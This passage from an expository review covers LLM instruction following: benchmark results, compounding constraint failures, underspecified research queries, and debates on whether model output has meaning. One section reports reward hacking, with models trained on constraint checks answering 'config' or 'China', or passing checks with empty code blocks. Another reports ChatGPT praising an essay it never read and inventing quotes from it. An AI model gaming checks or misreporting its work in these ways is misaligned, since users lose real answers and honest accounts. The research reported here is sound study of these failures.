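Quality rose slightly up to the middle level and fell at the top. The highest level added examples of other passages with their gaps filled, but no more information about what the passage should say, so the fall doesn't show that too much detail harms creative writing. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the examples drew the models' attention away from the story they were supposed to complete.

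Similarity rose most with the first instruction, which states the intent most clearly by telling the model to fill the gap. The next levels mainly explain how to fill it well, and similarity hardly changed.

There are also large differences between models that the average doesn't show. The smallest DeepSeek model's quality score fell from 3.32 to 2.33 when the prompt included examples, while Mistral Small and the largest Gemma 2 model got their highest scores with examples. Four of the 20 models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, got their highest quality score with no instructions at all. The judge's ratings correlated only moderately (about 0.6) with those of two human raters, so small differences in quality may not mean much.

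None of the ratings measured originality, and text on one or both sides of the gap already limited what the models could write. A request for a whole story gives the model far more room to fall back on defaults, such as the lighthouses that Hamilton and Mimno found. Asking for a story about a tax inspector in a desert town would rule out some of those defaults, but the story might still be very ordinary. If the user wanted the inspector to be sympathetic, the prompt would still omit that.

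## How reliably do models carry out exact instructions?

Adding detail to a prompt only helps if the model acts on it. Suppose Maya asks for a toast of no more than 300 words that mentions the bakery, thanks Tom by name and ends by asking the guests to stand. A model might meet every requirement except the length and write 340 words. Current models usually follow a few simple constraints like these, but fail much more often when constraints are unusual or numerous. A model can also satisfy every constraint with an answer that is useless to the person who asked.

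### How the tests work

Most tests of instruction following combine a task, such as writing a product description, with constraints on the output. A program checks the exact constraints, such as a word limit, and a judge, usually another language model, assesses the rest.

Researchers then score the response in one of two ways. Let vⱼ be 1 if the response meets constraint j and 0 if it doesn't. For k constraints,

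share of constraints met = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / k

whole-response score = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

Maya's 340-word toast meets three of the four constraints, so it scores 75% by the first formula and 0 by the second. Which formula is better depends on how the output will be used. Maya can cut forty words herself, but software that expects an exact format may reject the whole output for one error.

Checking responses with a program still involves some judgment. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the IFEval benchmark, acknowledged that very few instructions are completely verifiable, because there are always edge cases. For example, a program that counts words must treat "well-known" as either one word or two. Many benchmarks therefore report both a strict score and a loose one. The loose score also accepts a response that passes after the program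 removes the first or last line or some formatting, so an opening line like "Here is your toast:" doesn't make the response fail.

In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro was worse than people at judging whether responses followed instructions. It scored 0.68 at identifying violated constraints, and people scored 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### From IFEval to IFBench

The IFEval benchmark has 25 types of constraint, such as "write at least 25 sentences," and each prompt contains at most three. *Eureka* (2024) found that the strongest models were already approaching 100% on some categories, including writing in a specified language. Frontier models now score close to the maximum overall.

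*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tests the suspicion that models had learned IFEval's particular constraints instead of a general skill. Its benchmark, IFBench, adds 58 new types of constraint to real requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. One constraint requires two statements for every question in the text. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

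Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included difficult constraints in IFBench, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had overfitted to IFEval. But training on a wider range of constraints did help with unfamiliar ones. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on IFEval's constraints and 29 new types that don't appear in IFBench, its IFBench score rose from about 29% to about 45%.

### Several constraints in one conversation

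*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines up to three IFBench constraints in conversations with four to ten user messages. A simulated user states one constraint at the start and adds any others later, and the model's final reply has to satisfy all of them. The researchers kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. A second set of tasks uses semantic instructions, such as keeping up a persona. Three model judges, with some help from programs, assess whether the model followed these instructions.

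| Model | Exact constraints met | Tasks with every exact constraint met | Tasks with every semantic instruction met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.6% | 48.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.5% | 36.2% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.9% | 31.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 42.7% | 28.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40.2% | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 26.2% | 71.5% |
| Average of all 14 models | 37.5% | 25.1% | 64.5% |

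Xu and colleagues capped the common types of constraint and kept all the rare ones, so the 37.5% gives odd requirements more weight than they have in ordinary instructions. The hardest requirement was a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. The 12 models from outside the Gemini family failed all 369 of their attempts at it, while the two Gemini models occasionally succeeded. Most of the open models can also do better than the table shows, because they ran with reasoning turned off. Turning it on raised Qwen3.5 27B's success rate from 22.3% of tasks to 37.6%.

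In ComplexIF, the length of the conversation made no detectable difference, and models met constraints from the first message as often as recent ones. Laban and Hayashi found large losses in conversations, but their set-ups were different. In ComplexIF, a strong model had already written the earlier replies, so the model being tested didn't have to build on its own mistaken first draft.

### Constraints on part of a document

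Many real instructions apply to only part of a text. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models a topic, an outline and constraints for particular sections. For example, one section might have to be in German or explain how teams qualify for a tournament. Other tasks had no outline, and every constraint applied to the whole text. The score is a weighted share of the constraints met, so one failure doesn't reduce it to zero.

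| Model | Constraints tied to sections (0 to 1) | Constraints on the whole text (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The tasks with outlines came in four levels of density, from few constraints per section to many. Goldstein and colleagues compared sections that had the same number of constraints to see how their scores changed as constraints were added to the rest of the document. Each step up in density lowered a section's score by 0.4% for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, 1.5% for GPT-5.5, and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano.

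For some frontier models, the number of constraints within a section matters more than the total in the document. Claude Opus 4.8's score on short documents fell from 0.94 at the lowest density to 0.82 at the highest, and constraints elsewhere in the document would account for only about one of those 12 points. GPT-5.5 fits this pattern less well, since it lost only four points on the same documents and constraints elsewhere could account for nearly all of them.

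The leading models had more trouble with constraints on the whole text, even when there were few such constraints. Goldstein and colleagues don't establish why. They also didn't check each task for contradictory constraints, so some tasks may have been impossible to complete perfectly.

The scores near 1 may be too high. In a sample of 305 judgments, the judge model accepted 45 of the 78 answers that people had rejected. It accepted 68 of the 78 when it had to find the relevant passage in a full document.

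### Why long lists of instructions fail

If a model meets each constraint with probability p, and its failures are independent, the chance that it meets all k constraints is

P(all k) = pᵏ

A model that is 95% reliable on each constraint satisfies all ten only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and all twenty only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To satisfy all twenty 90% of the time, it would have to be about 99.5% reliable on each. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 85% with 19 requirements. By the same formula, only about 5% of its answers would have met all 19.

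The formula assumes that p stays the same as the list grows and that failures on different constraints are independent. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested both assumptions on 15 models, using 36 types of constraint, one to 12 constraints per prompt, and programs to do all the checking. A typical prompt might be to write a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e" or any word longer than eight letters.

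The first assumption failed. The average chance of meeting an individual constraint fell as the list grew, and it closely fitted

p(k) = 0.72 × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Vasileva fitted the curve to prompts with up to eight constraints. It gives 72% for one constraint and 41% for each of eight, and it predicted the results for nine to 12 constraints with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

The chance of meeting every constraint fell much faster, from 71% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight. Here the fitted curve was

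P(all k) = e^(−0.376k) + 0.003

so each extra constraint multiplied the chance of complete success by about 0.69. Vasileva calls this a phase transition, though the curve declines smoothly and has no sudden break.

The second assumption, that failures are independent, was only roughly right. If it held, models that met 41% of constraints when given eight would meet all eight about 0.08% of the time (0.41⁸), far below the actual 5.7%. Part of this gap comes from averaging strong and weak models together, but a gap also appears within a single model. When given six constraints, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of them, so it would have met all six 40% of the time if failures were independent. It actually did so at least 50% of the time.

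Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent because the average correlation between pairs of constraints was only 0.07. But small correlations can add up over a long list, and some combinations are easier than others. Some constraints also depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both a sentence count and an acrostic that needs one sentence per letter. Xu and colleagues found that models completed whole tasks more often than they would if failures were independent, by 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three.

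The falling p makes long lists harder than the simple formula implies, and the clustering of failures makes them easier. These two effects nearly cancel out in Vasileva's averages. Raising the 71% success rate on single constraints to the eighth power gives about 6%, close to the actual 5.7%. There is no reason to expect the effects to balance this closely for every model or set of constraints.

GPT-5.5 did best, and its chance of meeting every constraint fell below 50% only when it was given seven. Claude Opus 4.7 reached that point at six constraints, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other 12 models at three or fewer. Some failures occurred because models hit their output limit. Raising Claude Opus 4.7's limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved it from tenth place to second.

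Reliability also depends on the type of constraint. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 90% of the time overall. They produced the right number of sentences 100% of the time when that was the only constraint, but 54% overall. Producing a set number of sentences requires a model to keep count while doing everything else, which leaving out a word does not.

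Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. Asking for a plan first made no consistent difference. Having a model check and revise its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, let it handle at most one or two more constraints. The extra attempts helped only about two-fifths as much as independent attempts would have, because models tended to fail the same prompts each time. Richter and Papadakis similarly found that models wrote the same wrong program repeatedly.

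### Are these the constraints that users care about?

Some benchmarks include exact constraints that users are unlikely to want. Several IFBench constraints require a keyword at a specific position in the text, and an example task in LIFT calls for a section in German that uses the English word "tournament" at least three times.

Exact checks can also reject a response that a user would accept. In one ComplexIF task, the last word of each sentence in a poem had to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light," so it failed. A user who wanted the lines to flow into each other might have been pleased with the poem.

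Exactness matters more when software will read the output. *FireBench* (2026) calls IFEval's constraints "surface-level" and instead tests business requirements such as strict formats and a fixed order of items. *SEIF* (2026) describes two other tests that draw on real use. AgentIF has 707 instructions from 50 real applications, averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, and CFBench covers more than 200 real-life scenarios.

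The semantic half of ComplexIF imitates AdvancedIF, a benchmark for which experts wrote the prompts and criteria. Models met 90.6% of these semantic requirements, compared with 37.5% of the exact constraints. Tasks had an average of 6.8 requirements, and models missed at least one in about a third of tasks. For example, the instructions for a social media assistant said that its knowledge ended in early 2023 and that it should admit this when asked about later trends. When the user asked about June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro confidently described the "absolute latest playbook."

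Models rank similarly on exact and semantic instructions. Across the 14 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 means the same order. For seven open models, the ranking on ComplexIF's exact constraints also had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking on IFBench. This suggests that even odd constraints measure something useful, perhaps because a model that can keep track of a strange rule can also keep track of a sensible one.

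Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on exact constraints, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on semantic instructions. Claude's lead warrants some caution because Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the semantic tasks, and the researchers kept only those it could solve. It was also one of the three judges, although the other two ranked it first as well.

### Obeying the letter and missing the purpose

A model can also follow an instruction too literally. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, had three model judges rate how well frontier models answered the underlying requests in IFBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers in the response, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4." That reply got full marks on IFBench but 2.00 from the judges. The model could have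 met the constraint with a proper explanation that contained five numbers.

The frontier models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. Some constraints are incompatible with a good answer, so a lower rating doesn't always indicate a flaw in the model. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice, a rule that a model will struggle to follow while keeping the recipe usable.

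Training can make the problem worse. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the answer. By Bayes' rule,

P(y|x, c) ∝ P(c|y, x) · P(y|x)

The first factor on the right measures whether the answer meets the constraints, and the second measures whether it is a likely answer to the request. When developers train a model with rewards from programs that check constraints, the reward depends only on the first factor, so the model can earn it without answering the request.

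Yoon and colleagues trained small models in five configurations this way. On average, the models satisfied the constraints in 45% of IFBench prompts after training, up from 27%, but the quality of their answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. When asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, one model gave a clear explanation that met the constraint before training, but answered only "config" afterward. The released versions of OLMo 3 showed the same trade-off after a final stage of training that included constraint checks.

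Goldstein and colleagues trained a model on constraint checks. When the model was asked for a chapter of an alternative history of the 1911 Chinese revolution, with no word used more than four times, it answered "China" and earned the full reward. Its median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 over the first 180 steps of training.

Both teams found ways to reduce the problem. Goldstein and colleagues included requirements about content in the reward, and a model trained that way kept writing answers of several hundred words. Yoon and colleagues gave a bonus to answers whose likelihood, given the request alone, was close to that of the model's answers before training. This raised the share of prompts the model satisfied to only 35%, but quality stayed at 4.6. When the bonus had no upper limit on likelihood, the models earned it by repeating predictable phrases.

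On three benchmarks with broader criteria, training on constraint checks alone improved only 14 of 45 scores, compared with 40 for the method with the bonus. A high IFBench score therefore stops being a reasonable sign of general ability once developers start training for it.

Models sometimes use such loopholes even when a prompt contains many constraints. In Vasileva's tests, 82% of the responses that passed the check for code blocks did so with empty ones, which the checking program accepted because it looked only for the markers around the code.

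If Maya asks for a wedding toast of no more than 300 words, "To Leila and Tom!" meets the limit, but nobody would think that was what she wanted. Grice's cooperative principle explains why, since her limit is part of a request for a toast and doesn't replace it. Anthropic similarly tells Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally." Reading too liberally is also risky. A 340-word toast would probably do no harm at a wedding, but an application form with a 300-word limit might cut off the last forty words, and a model can't distinguish the two cases from the phrase "no more than 300 words" alone.

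## Why can an answer to a vague request look good and miss what the user needed?

A model can follow every instruction in a prompt and still not give the user what they needed, because the prompt left out something important. The clearest measurement of this comes from deep research agents, models that run a series of searches, read the results and write a long report with citations.

### Well-cited answers to a different question

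Wen and colleagues built their test, UNDERSPEC-DR, around the details that junior researchers added when they revised their queries. Of the incomplete original queries, 45% lacked scope, such as a period, place or population; 37% lacked a precise technical term; and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as a comparison the researcher wanted. About a fifth lacked more than one of these.

Three agents answered almost 900 benchmark queries, both in full and with these kinds of detail removed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer against the full query. These are the average scores on ResearchQA, the largest of the three benchmarks:

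| Agent | Full query | Without preferences | Without scope | Without technical terms | Without all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79% | 69% | 62% | 57% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 61% | 50% | 47% | 45% | 22% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84% | 76% | 68% | 62% | 33% |

The columns cover different sets of queries, because preferences could be removed only from the 27 of 500 queries that stated one. The gaps between columns are therefore approximate. The significance tests compared each reduced query with its own full version. Across the three agents and three benchmarks, removing scope lowered scores significantly in seven of nine cases, as did blurring technical terms. Removing preferences lowered them significantly in four cases. Removing everything lowered them significantly in all nine, by 60% to 65% on ResearchQA and by 26% to 53% on the other two benchmarks.

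One full query was about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. DR Tulu's answer scored 83%. When the query left out tonsillectomy, the score fell to 42%. The answer had shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, so it might have been very useful to a doctor whose patient was coughing up blood.

Leaving out a detail can also be harmless. The agent scored 59% on a question about activating zeolite with sodium hydroxide, and 84% on a version that replaced those names with "a mineral adsorbent" and "a base," because it discussed zeolite and sodium hydroxide anyway.

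Leaving out details affected the citations much less than it affected how well the answers fit the user's needs. With all three kinds of detail missing, the share of DR Tulu's cited documents that supported its claims barely changed, from 50.5% to 50.9%. For GPT-5.4 it fell from 70.9% to 68.8%, which wasn't a significant change. (Tongyi DeepResearch doesn't cite its sources.) Wen and colleagues conclude that vague queries don't cause more hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported claims. That goes a little too far, since they checked only claims with citations, and about half of DR Tulu's citations failed the check even when the query was complete. But a reader who checked the references would have had no more reason to distrust the answer about lungs than the answer about tonsils.

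### Where the agents' searches went

The agents' searches help explain the loss. Wen and colleagues traced each word or part of a word in a search to the first place it had appeared: the user's query, an earlier search or a document the agent had found. Some appeared in none of these, so they probably came from the model's training. With vaguer queries, the share from the user fell and the untraceable share usually rose. This is partly because a shorter query leaves the agent fewer words to reuse, but more of the replacements probably came from training than from the documents the agent had found.

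When all three kinds of detail were missing, the agents also switched more often between aspects of a topic and narrowed their searches less often. They found more new documents, but none of the three agents adopted more of the vocabulary in them, and two adopted less. Reading more didn't help the agents work out the user's question, perhaps because nothing in the documents could show what it was.

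Most responses did not acknowledge that the query was missing information. On ResearchQA queries with everything removed, this was true of 87% of responses from DR Tulu, 74% from GPT-5.4 and 93% from Tongyi DeepResearch. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of such cases, depending on the benchmark, while the other two almost never did. Agents sometimes stated an assumption and carried on, but those answers tended to lose more than answers that did not acknowledge a gap, probably because agents state assumptions when a query is especially unclear.

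Wen and colleagues also suggest that stronger research agents are more sensitive to missing detail, but the evidence is mixed. On ScholarQA-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored highest with full queries, and its score fell the least when detail was removed.

### Fewer ways to be visibly wrong

Someone who checks an answer against the request can catch only failures to meet the requirements it states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a toast has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of Maya's ten requirements. If her prompt states all ten, a judge who checks them will find at least one failure in 65% of toasts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it states five, the judge will find a failure in 41%. If it states none, the judge will find no failures, even in a toast that meets none of her requirements. Models also meet unstated requirements less often, so leaving requirements out of the prompt leads to more failures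 while making them harder for the judge to detect.

Peng (2026), in *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, found a pattern like this in a model judge's scores. Three Chinese models carried out 60 tasks in business, technical explanation and travel. Each task had a short version of 5 to 15 words and a detailed one that added the purpose, audience, scope, method, length and tone. DeepSeek-V3 scored the answers from 1 to 5:

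| What the judge scored | Short request | Detailed request |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.90 | 4.53 |
| Specificity | 4.31 | 4.02 |
| Keeping to the constraints | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Serving the user's goal | 4.34 | 4.61 |

All 180 answers to short requests got full marks for keeping to the constraints, because the requests contained none. They also beat the answers to detailed requests on overall quality, and lost only when the judge considered the user's goal. In one case, a short request about deciding penalties produced a literary essay on the tension between law and morality. The judge gave it 4 for quality and 2 for serving the goal, which was to help compliance officers make decisions. The answer to the detailed request was a table of severity levels with precedents, and it scored 5 on both.

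A serious weakness of the study, which Peng acknowledges, is that nobody recorded what a user wanted before writing the prompts. For short requests, the judge had to guess the most likely goal. For detailed ones, it could read the goal in the prompt, but a model had produced those prompts by expanding a short statement of the task, so the answers may have served a purpose added by the model. Peng also works for the company whose platform performs this expansion.

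The judge, DeepSeek-V3, was also one of the three models tested, and it gave its own answers almost perfect scores. Even without those answers, responses to detailed requests served the user's goal better than responses to short ones, scoring 4.41 against 4.05. The difference came from business and technical tasks. For travel, short requests did better (4.80 against 4.53), either because most people want similar things from a Tokyo itinerary or because the extra details gave the judge more to mark down.

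These results fit the idea that failures are harder to detect when a request is vague. They are also a reason to be cautious about any benchmark that gives full marks for constraints the request never set. They can't show that the detailed answers suited real people better.

### Fluency needs nothing from the user

A model learns grammar, structure and a warm tone in training, and it can apply them to any toast. It also learns what most wedding toasts contain, and post-training makes it favor the common choices even more. But only Maya can tell it that Leila never let anybody look after her. A toast written from a five-word prompt is therefore almost as polished as one written from a detailed prompt, but it leaves out nearly everything Maya wanted to say.

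When Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o classify their benchmark queries, it labeled 76% of them open-ended, meaning that several detailed answers would be possible. It labeled 18% as missing essential information and only 2% as ambiguous. If a request is obviously ambiguous, the reader may notice that the model chose the wrong meaning, but it is harder to notice that a complete, accurate answer to an open-ended question suits someone with different needs.

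An answer to a vague request tends to suit a particular kind of user. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the answers that GPT-4o gave without any context as better suited to people with a basic grasp of the subject than to experts. Its ratings also suggested that the answers suited Western users, people on middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. This pattern is tentative because Gemini's ratings correlated only moderately with people's ratings on age (0.65) and culture (0.53) and weakly on income (0.28), with only 25 queries for each. If it holds, a judge who resembles the users these answers suit will find little missing from them.

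### Clear prose as evidence of clear thought

Readers have long had a reason to trust clear writing. People who try to explain an idea they haven't worked out usually write unclearly until they work it out, so a clear page was some evidence that its author had done the thinking.

Bayes' rule shows what happens to this evidence when a model does the writing:

odds of a worked-out idea, given clear prose = odds beforehand × P(clear prose | worked-out idea) / P(clear prose | no worked-out idea)

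Suppose that writers with a worked-out idea write clearly 80% of the time, and writers without one do so 10% of the time. A reader who starts at even odds and then sees clear prose should move to odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%, that the writer had a worked-out idea. If both kinds of writer use a model that writes clearly 95% of the time, clear prose is equally likely from either, so the reader should stay at 50%. The prose is clear more often, but its clarity no longer helps the reader judge the thinking behind it.

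Other signs of care also become less reliable. A model can find references for a muddled argument and add replies to objections that the argument's author never considered. The research agents in UNDERSPEC-DR gave about as many sound citations when they answered the wrong question as when they answered the right one.

Clear prose was never as strong a sign of clear thinking as this argument requires, since politicians and schoolchildren have always been able to write smoothly with nothing to say. Messy prose was also an unfair basis for judging people writing in a second language, who may have a precise idea and lack only the English to express it. A model's help can make their writing reflect their ideas more accurately.

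A more damaging objection is that the result depends on the prompt. An author who gives the model two pages of argument, rejects its first draft and corrects its second has done the thinking, and the finished text can express it. Such text would be good evidence of a worked-out idea if readers could identify it. But readers don't see the prompt, and an author who typed one line may have produced something equally smooth. Publishing the prompt would restore much of the lost evidence.

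Some people say they can recognize empty model prose by its style. They may be right about the cases they catch, but they never find out about the good model prose they mistook for a person's or the dull human prose they attributed to a model. Only blind tests could show how often they are right. The possibility of such mistakes weakens the claim that model prose is usually empty. It doesn't make clear prose good evidence, though, because readers who can't tell who wrote a text have reason to discount clarity in any text.

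### What people say when they rate or use the text

Most of the scores so far came from model judges, but in *Implicature in Interaction (2025)* people rated responses to 30 prompts. They used one scale for how well a response matched the prompt's implied intent and another for its clarity, coherence and usefulness. It is right to rate these separately, but the raters had to infer the intent from the same prompt as the model, so the raters and the model could make the same mistake about what the prompt's writer wanted. The experiment also varied whether the model received help with implied meaning, not how vague the request was.

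Studies of writers come closer to showing what the user intended. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate (2026)* asked people to complete metaphors beginning "It feels like." In one condition, a model offered suggestions that writers could adopt, change or ignore. In another, writers composed their own metaphor first and the model then refined it. Those first drafts record what the writers had in mind before the model contributed, which would let researchers measure directly how faithful the refined versions were. There is no such record for writers who started with the model's suggestions, and some of them may have had nothing in mind yet.

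People seem to want help most when they know least about what they want to say. In *From Use to Oversight (2026)*, people working with an AI writing assistant said they most often used its suggestions when they didn't know what to write next or needed to connect two ideas. A writer in that position can judge whether a suggested sentence sounds good, but has no settled message to compare it with. These were interview comments, and the study didn't measure whether the suggestions suited the writers' purposes.

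*Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms (2025)* found that people who wrote to convey settled ideas, as in academic work and other nonfiction, wanted to control the planning but were open to help with the wording. Writers who cared most about form often wanted to control the wording and were open to help with the planning. One said that ideas are "kind of out in the ether" and that the writing itself set them apart as a writer. A professional writer said that a model trained on their style would leave them feeling "a little violated." If these writers gave a model a precise statement of their ideas, the request would still leave out the form they cared about.

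None of these studies varies how vague a request is and has people rate both how good the result looks and how well it fits requirements recorded beforehand. A fairly simple experiment could do this. Each participant would write down their requirements, then send a vague prompt and a precise one. Strangers would rate the quality of both outputs without seeing the requirements, and the participants would rate the fit. Until someone runs it, the evidence that vague requests reduce fit more than polish will come mainly from model judges and from citations, which are only one part of how good a report looks.

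### If nobody had a message in mind, does the text say anything?

When Maya types a five-word request and gets a toast about love as a journey, she didn't choose that message, and the model probably has no intentions. Some philosophers conclude that the toast has no meaning.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions. They conclude that language models' outputs are meaningless because the models don't have such intentions.

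For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." She means the animal, but everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention fixed what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, since any string of letters could belong to many possible languages. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain and means footwear in Canada, so something about the speaker has to settle which convention applies. The speaker needn't think about this consciously. In Sita's case, it is enough that the concept of the animal leads her to use the word.

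To support the second premise, they argue that models learn statistical relations between tokens and nothing that connects those tokens to the world. They also claim that a model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the equipment. This last claim is wrong about modern models. A token starts with the same representation each time, but later layers adjust it to the surrounding words, so "bat" in a sentence about caves ends up with different numbers from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. The broader argument could still hold, because a model could distinguish two uses of a word without intending either.

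Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why the output seems meaningful by comparing it to a trail in the sand that an ant has accidentally left in the shape of an English sentence. A passer-by reads the trail as if a competent speaker had written it, which gives it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz" meaning. People can learn from chatbots by reading their output the same way. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, a sensible reader takes the word to mean the animal, because that reading is relevant and likely to be true.

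Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, accept that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but they reject the premise that words need such intentions to be meaningful, even when people use them. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae and accidentally says "rats." The contestant loses the point because the answer is false. The answer still has a meaning, although the contestant never intended to say anything about rats. Similarly, a doctor might accidentally send a nurse a text meant for the doctor's child about a test at 4 p.m. A nurse who then tests a patient at four can fairly claim to have followed the message.

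On their account, an output contains a real word if the process that produced it selected the word from a stored vocabulary and that vocabulary traces back through other users to the word's origin. The conventions of the language then give the word its meaning. A trail in the sand contains no real words because nothing selected them. A language model's output meets both conditions, because the model learned its vocabulary from people's writing and its internal activity distinguishes the senses of a word.

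This also handles Sita's case, since her mind selected the word for the animal. The slips are strong evidence that a word can keep its meaning when the speaker didn't intend to use it, but weaker evidence about a system that never intends anything. The contestant is a competent speaker who was trying to say something in English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a slip gets its meaning from that background.

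They also offer a thought experiment against the idea that a model inherits meaning from its training text. In it, a community speaks a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing could end up with exactly the same internal numbers and outputs as one trained on English, so the meanings made no difference to the model. But if a word's history fixes its meaning, as Stone and Stojnić hold, two identical models with different histories would be using different words. The thought experiment persuades only someone who already thinks that meaning has to affect the model's workings.

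Words that depend on context are harder for Stone and Stojnić to explain. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him," the pronoun refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares what two people did to him. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language fix what the pronoun refers to once the relation between the two halves is settled. When a person writes the sentence, we would naturally say that what they had in mind settles the relation. It is less clear what settles it when a chatbot writes the sentence and the surrounding text fits both readings. Perhaps some internal state of the model does, or perhaps the sentence has two meanings and no fact decides between them. In the second case, some outputs would be indeterminate, but it wouldn't follow that all of them are meaningless.

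Stone and Stojnić better explain how people criticize chatbots. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It called one of them "stunning" without having retrieved it, and later quoted lines she hadn't written. People would naturally complain that these statements were false, and a statement has to mean something to be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say only that the statements were false as Guinzburg interpreted them, which is consistent but makes an ordinary complaint oddly roundabout.

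Neither argument is mainly about the difference between vague and precise requests. If outputs are meaningless because the model has no intentions, a toast from Maya's most detailed prompt is as meaningless as one from her five-word prompt. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow in passing that a model's use of a word like "tall" might be "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt, and a detailed prompt would give the model more to draw on. On Stone and Stojnić's view, both toasts are meaningful, but they call meaning "a low bar." They explicitly leave aside whether the chatbot itself means what its sentences say.

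Grice's distinction between what words mean and what a speaker means by them fits Maya's problem better than either conclusion. The sentences about love as a journey have a meaning in English, but nobody has yet meant anything by them. If she reads the toast aloud at the wedding, she becomes their speaker, and the guests will reasonably assume she chose to talk about journeys because that was what she wanted to tell her sister.

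## What happens to a message the writer has already worked out?

Suppose Maya writes her toast herself and asks a model only to fix the grammar. Her message is already on the page, so the model only has to correct the errors and leave the rest alone. Models can do this when the request is strict, but when asked more loosely to polish or improve a text, they often change how strongly the writer makes a claim, and sometimes the claim itself.

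### Essays about money and happiness

The broadest study of this problem is *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* by Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026). They first asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model, while the other 55 could use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as much or as little as they liked.

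Before analyzing the results, the researchers divided the second group by how people had used the model. They classed people as light users if they estimated that the model had written less than 40% of their essay and the record of their conversation supported this. There were 28 light users and 27 heavy users.

GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without a model (p = 0.017). This increase is relative, so a share of 40%, for example, would rise to about 68%. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

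Random assignment doesn't make this comparison fair, because people chose how heavily to use the model. Those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more, and might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access to the model with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If light users were neutral as often as people without the model, the rise across all 55 would be about 34% (27/55 × 68.9%).

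The researchers also didn't ask participants for their opinions beforehand, so some may have meant their essays to be neutral. One participant asked the model for an objective opening, a more subjective passage, a conclusion and a one-line closer, but never stated a view. The model's essay called the relationship between money and happiness "multifaceted." That looks more like a default answer to a vague request than a distortion of a message the participant had already worked out.

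### The same drafts, revised by students and by models

The second part of the study started from finished drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students had each written an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. They used five instructions:

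| Type of revision | What the prompt asked for |
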